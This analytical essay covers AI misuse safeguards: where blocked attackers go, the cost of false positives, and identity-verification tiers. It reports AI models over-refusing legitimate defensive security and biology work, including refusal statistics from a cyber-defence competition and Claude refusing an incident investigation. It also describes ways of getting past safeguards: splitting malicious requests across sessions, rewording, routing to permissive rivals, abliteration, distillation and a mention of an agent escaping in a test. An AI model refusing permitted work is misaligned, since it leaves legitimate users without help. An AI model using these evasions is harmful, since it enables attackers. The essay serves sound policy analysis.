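Friction probably helps more when the attacker's project takes longer than a jailbreak lasts. Someone who needs a single piece of malware could finish in an afternoon, before the developer notices. Someone who needs months of help with laboratory work would have to get past many fixes and avoid a ban. Friction should therefore work better against slow biological projects than against quick cyberattacks, unless the attacker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

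## Where do blocked attackers go?

Most people who can't get an answer from one AI model have other ways to get it, and few crimes need the best model available. A rational attacker weighs money, time and the risk of getting caught, and takes the least burdensome route to a good enough answer.

Often the easiest option for a blocked attacker is to stay with the same AI system and ask differently. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The developer then split the work into small pieces across later sessions, and the safeguards caught less of it. In another case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

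When rewording a blocked request fails, attackers can go elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) lists four ways they get AI: commercial models, stolen credentials, open-weight models they run themselves, and tools sold to criminals. They can also use an older model or do without AI.

| Route | Safeguards that still apply | Main cost to the attacker |
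|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Whatever that company uses | Finding a more permissive service |
| Older model from the same company | Often looser blocking, but the same bans | Worse answers |
| Open-weight model | None, once stripped | Hardware, effort and often worse answers |
| Criminal service | Often those of a commercial model underneath | Fees and the risk of a scam |
| Stolen access | Refusals and classifiers | Stealing or buying keys that may soon stop working |
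| No AI | None | Time and skill |

### What an attacker loses by switching

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give a formula for how much a strong model adds:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model - success rate with a weak, unguarded model

Both rates refer to the same set of harmful tasks. The attacker asks the weak model directly but may have to jailbreak the strong one.

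Suppose 100 attackers want to write a convincing phishing email. 95 would succeed with a jailbroken strong model, and 90 would succeed with a weak model that anyone can download, so the strong model's uplift is 5 percentage points. Even a perfect safeguard on the strong model would prevent only five successes, because 90 attackers would still succeed with the weak model.

Now suppose the task is to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software, and 60 attackers would succeed with the strong model but only five with the weak one. The uplift is 55 points, so the same safeguard prevents 55 successes. Brown and colleagues point out that most existing safety tests resemble the phishing case. An internet search or an unguarded open-weight model can solve most of the tasks in those tests, so they can't show what a strong model adds.

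The number of successes a block prevents depends on how often attackers succeed with their best remaining alternative, which may not be the weak model. If a rival company's model has looser safeguards and would let 40 of the 100 attackers find the flaw, blocking the first model prevents 20 successes instead of 55.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who is blocked switches to another model. This underrates safeguards against casual misusers, some of whom will stop. But it can overrate safeguards against skilled attackers, who can combine models. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, an attacker asks the strong model a series of innocent-looking questions and uses the weak one to put the answers together.

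### Rival models and older ones

Some attackers automate the switch to a rival's model. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that supplied AI to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic's biology classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. They later wrote a test to check that these requests went to a more permissive model instead of Claude.

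Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, with Claude providing editorial help. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and similar work can lead to vaccines. Getting around one company's block took little effort, but Anthropic doesn't report how good the competitor's answers were, so it is unclear how much the block hindered the scientists.

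In another case, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that they provided limited uplift, mostly "clerical assistance", but it counts help with designing the study under that heading, although that sounds like more than clerical work. The safeguard seems to have given the researcher a worse assistant without stopping the project.

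Attackers who use several companies' models were not necessarily blocked by one of them, so counting them all as displaced would overstate displacement. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 fake people. It used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and to suggest short replies for the real people it paid to appear alongside the fake ones. The studio apparently chose each model for the job it did best, and almost nothing in the conversations triggered a refusal.

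### Criminal services that resell ordinary models

An attacker who can't jailbreak a model can pay someone else to do it. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 commercial services and 198 publicly accessible projects that offered malicious uses of AI in 2023. Most could write malicious code, and many could write phishing emails. Prices ran from about $5 to $199 a month, compared with $399 for one piece of conventional malware on an underground forum.

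These services were mostly small and unreliable. WormGPT, the best known, took $28,325 in 84 payments over less than two months. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access. Many sellers depended on commercial models, especially OpenAI's, and three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the old models behind them in January 2024. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had tested were still available.

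The market has since settled down, but its products have changed less than their advertising suggests. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found a few longer-lasting sellers at the end of 2025 but no models that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own infrastructure. Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what it claimed was an uncensored model on its own machines, but their analysis suggested that it secretly passed requests to mainstream models such as Google's. Rapid7 (2026) also describes a volatile market in which some services just repackage public models at inflated prices.

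A blocked attacker who buys such a service may therefore be returning to a mainstream model through a middleman. The service helps people who can't jailbreak the model themselves, but they still depend on the company they were trying to avoid. If that company blocks the jailbreak or revokes the seller's key, every customer can lose access at once. Ciancaglini and Sancho similarly describe revoking a key as a "kill switch" for malware that gets new code from an AI model while it runs.

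Some criminals don't use AI for the task. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that low-skilled offenders got little use from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. A safeguard that stops these offenders from writing malware with AI may change nothing, because they would have downloaded it anyway.

### Stolen keys

A stolen access key lets attackers use a model under someone else's name and at someone else's expense, which makes it a good way to get around a ban or a regional restriction. But it normally leads to the same model with the same refusals and classifiers, so it doesn't help much in getting around a refusal.

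Criminals connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some attackers also keep spare accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

An attacker who moves to the black market may get a worse model than they paid for and have their credentials stolen. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model. Its software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

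### Running a model at home

Open-weight models offer the most complete escape from safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, mainly by tracing which models and training data they came from. All 84 models in a random check were uncensored. Some developers had trained models on data without refusals. Others had used abliteration, which removes the part of a model's internal activity that produces refusals, without retraining.

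Twenty-five of these models had more than a million downloads each. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million, but most of those presumably had nothing to do with crime, because it is a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation for developers to build on. The researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, though experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT.

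Early in 2026, many criminals who had looked into running a model themselves were disappointed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that forum users wanted their own models to avoid moderation, bans and monitoring. They estimated that a useful system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train. A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Even people with openly malicious aims found commercial models more useful.

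RAPTOR's developers, who make an open-source tool for security research, found a similar result when they compared models. Leading commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about $0.03 per flaw, while code from the locally run models was "often broken".

This evidence may be out of date. Forum users had installed versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes that date from 2023, so their complaints are weak evidence about the best open-weight models of 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found users recommending leading Chinese open-weight models in combination with privacy proxies and uncensored services. Check Point Research also warns that the most capable attackers leave few traces on forums. Those attackers may be much better at running their own models than the people who complain there.

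An attacker may also need the strong model for only part of the job. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic banned the consultant and ended the engineering help. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built an offline simulation toolkit before it was banned. In such cases a safeguard has to work while the attacker is still building the system, because the attacker may not need the model afterwards.

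### Why Fable hardly appears

Fable and Mythos barely appear in Anthropic's September report. Their stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers or pushed them to the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that appear there instead. But Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and attackers had little time to try Fable.

The one case that involved Fable is good evidence of displacement. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

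But it isn't clear how much harm this prevented. Zhipu had lost access to Fable's hacking skills, but it found another leading model to learn from, the other company's best. It used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

Fable 5's late release probably explains much of the rest. Four of the five biology cases came to light in May, before the model came out, and the dating-app activity that Anthropic measured took place in April, so none of these people could have chosen Fable.

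It is harder to judge how much misuse Anthropic misses. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) describes the cases as those Anthropic "detected", so they exclude any it missed. Anthropic stores all Fable traffic for a month, so it should be less likely to miss misuse there than on older models. But anyone skilled enough to jailbreak Fable may also be unusually good at hiding.

There is no direct evidence that anyone gave up on a crime because Fable was too hard to misuse, though some people may have. A year of data on every model, adjusted for usage, would make comparisons between them much more informative.

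### A weaker substitute that keeps improving

Moving attackers to a weaker model is a partial success, and its value depends on how much weaker the model is. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the version of Gemini that Xanthorox apparently used. By July 2026, an open-weight model was good enough for Hugging Face to use in analysing a real attack.

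In late 2026, the best open-weight models probably trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. The gap varies by task, and it is wider for attackers who have only an ordinary computer and can't rent the expensive hardware that the best open-weight models need.

Even if the gap between closed and open-weight models never narrows overall, it closes for each particular task. Suppose that in January a closed model gives attackers a 60% chance of finding a certain kind of software flaw, while the best open-weight model gives them 5%. If the open-weight model improves by five percentage points a month, the closed model's uplift falls from 55 points in January to 30 in June and zero in December. By then the best closed models may be just as far ahead on harder tasks, but blocking attackers from using them no longer reduces their chance of finding this kind of flaw.

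Delaying attackers by months is less useful when there is no equivalent of a software patch. Delaying someone who wants to make a dangerous virus, for example, is useful only if governments use the time to improve vaccines, monitoring or controls on laboratory materials.

Distillation may shorten the delay. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used the answers to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model.

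CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three US government agencies also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models. But Anthropic competes with these companies and does not estimate how many months distillation saves them.

Distillation can also let one company's weak safeguard help attackers who never use its models. Zhipu makes GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to. If a later open-weight release includes hacking skills copied from a rival's model, every blocked attacker will have a better model to fall back on.

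### Do benefits spread between AI services?

Safeguards at one company could also reduce misuse at others, but refusals are unlikely to do this by making offenders unsure which models will refuse them. The bus cameras protected even the buses without them, but the children couldn't tell which buses had cameras. AI users can find out which models will help them by asking, and Check Point Research found a forum user sharing a table of unrestricted assistants.

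It is more plausible that some blocked attackers get discouraged. Forum users who asked for Claude jailbreaks learned that the easy public ones were gone and that developing new ones was expensive because the accounts eventually got banned. Some of these users may have lost interest in using AI for crime altogether. But plenty of others evidently have not, since ReliaQuest describes a broad underground market for jailbreaks, discounted accounts and uncensored models.

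Companies can also deliberately help each other stop attackers. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya, in batches of 50. Anthropic also told other AI companies how the dating-app studio was using their models. By sharing information this way, companies can follow an attacker from one service to the next, but only after someone has noticed the misuse.

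Nobody seems to have measured diffusion between AI services. Researchers would need to know how much misuse several companies had before and after one of them changed its safeguards, and they would need a way to account for trends that affected them all. Companies mostly publish selected cases, which don't show how much misuse there was in total.

### What a shared minimum would change

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers will probably try several models, so security depends heavily on the weakest ones they can reach. Alongside its jailbreak tests, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that every leading model should withstand. The standard relies only on defences that some developers already use, and FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

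An example shows why the weakest service matters so much. Suppose an attacker can try five services, four that block a harmful request 90% of the time and one that blocks it 50% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one service answers is about 67% (1 - 0.9^4 × 0.5). Improving one of the strong services from 90% to 99% lowers that chance only to 64%, while improving the weak service to 90% lowers it to 41%.

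Real results would not be independent, since a prompt that works on one model is often more likely to work on another. The attacker could also reword the request and try all five again. But the comparison shows why improving an already strong safeguard may achieve less than adding a basic one elsewhere, just as putting better locks on new cars would have done less than putting locks on the remaining old ones.

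A minimum standard would have to cover older models too. Zhipu could still use Opus 4.6 after it gave up on Fable, and the bird flu researcher used only models with weaker safeguards. Developers could retire older models or protect them better, but those that provide little uplift don't need the strictest safeguards. The standard should therefore depend on what a model can do rather than on whether it is the company's newest.

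Open-weight models limit what any such standard can achieve. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 attackers would find a software flaw with the strong model, 40 with a rival's and five with an open-weight one. Good safeguards on the strong model alone prevent 20 successes, and if the rival matches them, the total rises to 55. Once 40 attackers can also succeed with open-weight models, the total stays at 20 even if the rival improves its safeguards.

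Developers and governments also have no agreed method for judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate or for comparing safeguards across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI. A standard built from known attacks could also encourage developers to defend against those attacks and neglect others. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret, which may reduce that risk.

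A shared standard could also leave honest users with fewer alternatives. Someone whom one company blocks by mistake can often take the same request to another, but couldn't if every company blocked the same requests.

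## What do honest users lose?

The rarer misuse is, the more honest requests a safeguard blocks for each malicious one. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, or about 105 honest requests for each malicious one.

The general formula is:

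honest blocks per malicious block = (false positive rate × honest requests) / (catch rate × malicious requests)

With the same classifier, the ratio changes enormously with the base rate, which is the share of requests that are malicious.

| Malicious requests per million | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest blocks per malicious block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 1,050 |
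| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | about 1 |

Catching more malicious requests barely improves the ratio of honest to malicious requests blocked. If the classifier caught 99% of the 100 malicious requests instead of 95%, it would still block 101 honest requests for each malicious one. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with the catch rate still at 95%, would lower that number to about 11.

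Requests about altering a virus are probably malicious more often than requests about recipes, so a classifier that covers only the riskiest topics should block fewer honest requests for each malicious one it blocks than a classifier that covers every topic.

### Why the ratio doesn't settle the matter

Airports screen a vast number of honest passengers for every hijacker, but that alone doesn't make metal detectors a bad idea. What matters is how much each mistake costs and how much harm each correct block prevents. In simplified form, a safeguard is worthwhile if:

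malicious blocks × share that prevent the harm × harm per case > honest blocks × cost per honest block

If each wrongly blocked user loses a few minutes, worth $2, the 9,999 wrongful blocks cost about $20,000. If blocking an attacker always prevents the harm, the safeguard pays for itself when the average harm is above $210. But if 80% of the blocked attackers succeed with another model, only 19 blocks prevent harm, and the threshold rises to about $1,050. The safeguard could still be worthwhile against ransomware but not against spam.

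Biology is harder because the worst case is so bad. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks ten million harmless biology questions a year at a cost of $5 each, or $50 million in total. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage, the classifier is worthwhile as long as it reduces the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a developer can defend almost any amount of blocking this way, and a critic can't easily prove the developer wrong.

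### A safety margin for Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately gave the classifiers a safety margin, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a stricter setting misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

The margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the boundary, so if the margin is wide, the content they reach is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate users.

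Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost everything in biology. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed them sending basic questions about cancer to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 also handed over to the weaker model when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease). Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

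Users could at least see those switches, but they could not see another safeguard, which applied to requests for help with AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would still respond to these requests, but that Anthropic would deliberately limit the quality of its answers without telling the user.

### Under 5% of what?

Anthropic's launch figures made honest users' losses sound small. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also estimated that the hidden restriction on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The two figures differ because they cover different safeguards and have different denominators.

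A session counts once as affected, whether the classifier blocks one of its requests or all of them. If every session had 100 requests and each affected session had a single block, 5% of sessions would be affected but 0.05% of requests would be blocked. Both figures would describe the same blocks. Someone whose long coding job stops at request 60 may care little that the other requests were fine.

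The share of sessions interrupted understates the effect on people who work on a blocked subject, because the average includes people who never ask about it. If 4% of sessions are about biology and the classifier interrupts all of them, the overall rate is 4%, but the rate for biologists is 100%.

Outside tests in June suggest that the real differences were almost this large. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected results from several organisations that test AI models:

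| What the tester or company counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All user sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Tasks in a general index of useful work (Artificial Analysis) | about 8% |
| Long tasks that the model carries out as an agent (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |

Test questions are not a sample of what people normally ask, so the lower rows don't refute Anthropic's figure. But they show that an average can understate how much safeguards affect biologists.

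The affected 0.03% of traffic would be similarly concentrated in a few organisations. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect at least 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1). The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

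### Nineteen days without the model

Three days after the launch, nobody could use Fable 5, because the US government had reacted to the Amazon researchers' bypass. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Amazon told US officials it had reached capabilities that threatened national security.

Anthropic disputes that. It reproduced the researchers' exploit with weaker models and found that several of them, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. It named the models it tested, so its account is easier to check than anonymous descriptions of Amazon's report.

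On 12 June the government applied export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the security teams that used Mythos 5 to protect important software. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

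If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the response harmed honest users far more than the bypass did. But the government had to act before anyone had established this, and the two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

The classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives in routine coding. it-daily.net's *False Positives* describes complaints from Reddit users that the new safeguards kept sending software tasks to Opus 4.8. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a later comparison supports them. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower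 than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the difference to cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

### What changed in August

An update to Anthropic's biology classifier in early August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The update mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, along with doctors and nurses.

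A developer can cut false positives by loosening the boundary, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making the classifier better at telling similar requests apart, which can help honest users without helping attackers. Anthropic describes the update as a mixture of both. It says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many more it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much the update reduced safety, if at all.

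An 85% cut in fallbacks still leaves about one in seven. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) quotes one observer joking that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

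### The case for blocking first and refining later

Anthropic argues that a crude classifier let it release Fable 5 sooner. Waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Anthropic's tests also suggested that the model could give someone building a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else, and the company worried that skilled attackers would disguise their work as ordinary research.

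This is a good argument if the alternative was to delay the launch. A biologist who asked Fable 5 a question in June usually got an answer from Opus 4.8, the best generally available Claude model before the launch. She missed an improvement but was hardly worse off than in May, while lawyers and programmers got a better model.

It is a weaker argument against launching with a narrower classifier. Anthropic removed most of the fallbacks with several weeks of work, much of it spent describing harmless uses in more detail. Some of that work might have been possible before the launch, though it would have competed for the same staff. Anthropic says it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch.

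Users also had no say in the tradeoff, which helped some of them by restricting others. Programmers, for example, got a new model early partly because Anthropic was willing to block nearly every biologist.

### Students defending a network

Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, because people who defend computers need to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise, so every request was legitimate.

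Models refused 12.2% of the prompts (291). This counts deflections and vague answers as well as outright refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most important work:

- 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer
- 34.3% for malware analysis
- 22.7% for looking for vulnerabilities
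- 18.9% for responding to an incident
- none for reading logs

Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Surprisingly, they also refused more often when students mentioned that they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation may draw attention to how sensitive a request is, or that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them. Some distrust is reasonable, but if models become less helpful when honest users explain themselves, those users have a reason to leave the explanation out.

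The researchers tested whether the claims themselves caused refusals by rewriting prompts to remove them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claims caused some refusals, but the researchers don't report resending the original prompts unchanged. Models sometimes answer a request they refused a moment earlier, so part of the fall could be chance.

Some of the other results rest on very few prompts. The study reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts that had both an attack-related word and a claim of permission. Judging from the published percentages, the study had only about ten such prompts, and models refused about five of them. The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could also come from a small number of prompts, since 7 refusals out of 16 would produce it.

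Another weakness is that a program labeled an answer a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a virus might easily call a file potentially malicious, so the program may have overcounted refusals in the categories with the highest refusal rates.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had marked 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate of 12.2% may not be one. The reported agreement of 80% implies that 35 of the 100 answers the program marked were not refusals and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Marked answers were much rarer in the full dataset, so if the error rates were the same there, the mistakes would nearly cancel out and the overall rate would still be about 12%. The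 comparisons between types of task are less reliable, because the errors probably weren't spread evenly across them.

The study also can't show that refusals made anyone worse at defending a network. Campbell and colleagues say they compared teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, but don't report the result.

All three models date from 2024, and Fable 5 relies much more on separate classifiers, so we can't assume these percentages hold in 2026. In Vals AI's test, Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions, which suggests that the problem had become worse on the strongest public model. But the test didn't use students' requests, and it doesn't show whether mentioning permission still backfires.

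### Refusals, weaker answers and delays

The same block can barely affect one user but stop another completely, depending on how they access the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5's classifiers sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Software developers who connected to the model directly got no answer unless they had switched on this fallback.

In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 answered most of the blocked questions correctly, so users with the fallback could have lost at most 7 percentage points compared with a perfect model, while users without it lost at least 38.

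A weaker answer probably hurts users more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for tasks Opus 4.8 did partly or entirely. Some of this gap may be because the blocked tasks were harder. Mid-task switches can also be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work.

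A secretly weakened answer is worse than an open fallback or a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend days on it or conclude that the idea doesn't work. Secret weakening also gives users reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including those the developer didn't weaken.

Delay matters most when a person has little time or no way to try again. Some Fable 5 users' sessions stopped partway through a task. Campbell and colleagues did not test AI agents, but they argue that agents are especially vulnerable to refusals, because a person can reword a refused request, while an agent might skip a step and still report that it has secured the system.

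Even monitoring, which blocks nobody, can keep honest users from using a model. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on Fable 5 because the tests use secret questions and Anthropic stores the model's traffic for 30 days. A hospital or law firm with confidential records might reasonably decline to use the model for the same reason.

### Who bears the cost

Security teams have the most to lose from a short delay. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Russian for "AI refused to investigate an incident"; Antipov, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agent, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit much like using one. OpenAI had switched off its own classifiers for the test in which its agent escaped, so the defenders faced restrictions that the attacker did not.

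David Bianco of Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty". He argues that attackers can choose a permissive model, while a company's security team often has to follow its supplier's rules. He advises security teams to measure how often AI refuses their legitimate work and to prepare their own model before an emergency. The advice is sensible, and it shows that the loss is partly avoidable, as it was for Hugging Face once it ran GLM 5.2 itself.

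A small firm would find that much harder. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, while a dental practice with one IT contractor is unlikely to have the hardware or expertise. Bianco suggests that companies in the same industry could share the cost of a defensive model. Until they do, small firms probably depend more on mainstream models than large companies or skilled attackers do. They are also less likely to get early access to specialised versions, since Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. There is little direct evidence of how much small firms have lost, because published tests measure requests and tasks, not business size.

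Biologists who design molecules or study viruses face a longer exclusion from Fable. The August update mainly helped people with general questions about biology and left these researchers' work blocked. They can still use Opus, but they lose more by not having Fable as it gets better at biology. Some can regain access by proving who they are, though this takes paperwork.

Most blocks probably did patients little harm, because Opus 4.8 could answer basic questions about cancer well. The main exceptions would be complicated cases where the stronger model might notice something Opus 4.8 missed. A patient would have no way of knowing this had happened, because they would see only a notice that a different model had answered.

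### When nobody gets the model

Withholding a model affects everyone, including people who would never have triggered a classifier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to build the technology safely. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (see also Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

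Johnson's article conflates the release pause with a separate decision in the essay. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay concerns a future model and does not change what customers can use now. Inadequate misuse safeguards affect honest users directly through the release pause, which keeps finished models from the public.

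In June Anthropic had made the opposite choice, releasing Fable 5 with crude classifiers to avoid a delay. Honest users as a whole usually lose less this way. Suppose 100 honest users would each gain one unit of value a week from a new model, and five of them work on a blocked subject. If the developer releases the model with a classifier that blocks all five, those users lose a total of 40 units over eight weeks. If it delays the release by eight weeks instead, the 100 users lose a total of 800.

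But broad blocking works only if attackers can't get around it. Blocking more borderline requests helps when a classifier can't reliably distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, but it does much less against a universal jailbreak, which can get a model to answer both. Amodei's explanation doesn't make clear which weakness Anthropic found. If it was a universal jailbreak, blocking more honest biologists would not have made the new models safe to release.

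The loss from withholding a model is also the easiest to overlook, because the people who would have benefited get no notice that they've lost anything and aren't counted in any false positive rate. Fable 5's users, by contrast, saw a notice each time a classifier sent their question elsewhere, and within two months their complaints had helped make the case for a better classifier.

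## Can identity checks move the cost off honest users?

When honest and malicious requests look the same, a developer can try to distinguish between the users instead. A user proves once who they are and what work they do, and the developer loosens the safeguards on their account. This verification replaces unverified claims of permission in prompts, which can make a model more likely to refuse.

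Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 100 of them mean harm. A classifier that blocks all of them turns away 9,900 honest people. If a verification programme instead approves 80% of the honest people and 5% of the malicious ones, it lets in 7,920 honest people and five attackers, so about one approved user in 1,600 means harm.

But 95 of the 2,075 users who remain unverified mean harm, which is 4.6% instead of the original 1%. A developer could use that higher rate as a reason to block unverified users more strictly than before, even though the other 1,980 are honest people who couldn't verify their identity or didn't want to.

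### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models block most cybersecurity work. The programme used to offer professionals a single level of looser safeguards. Since October 2026 it has had three, which Anthropic sets out in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target wait |
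|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
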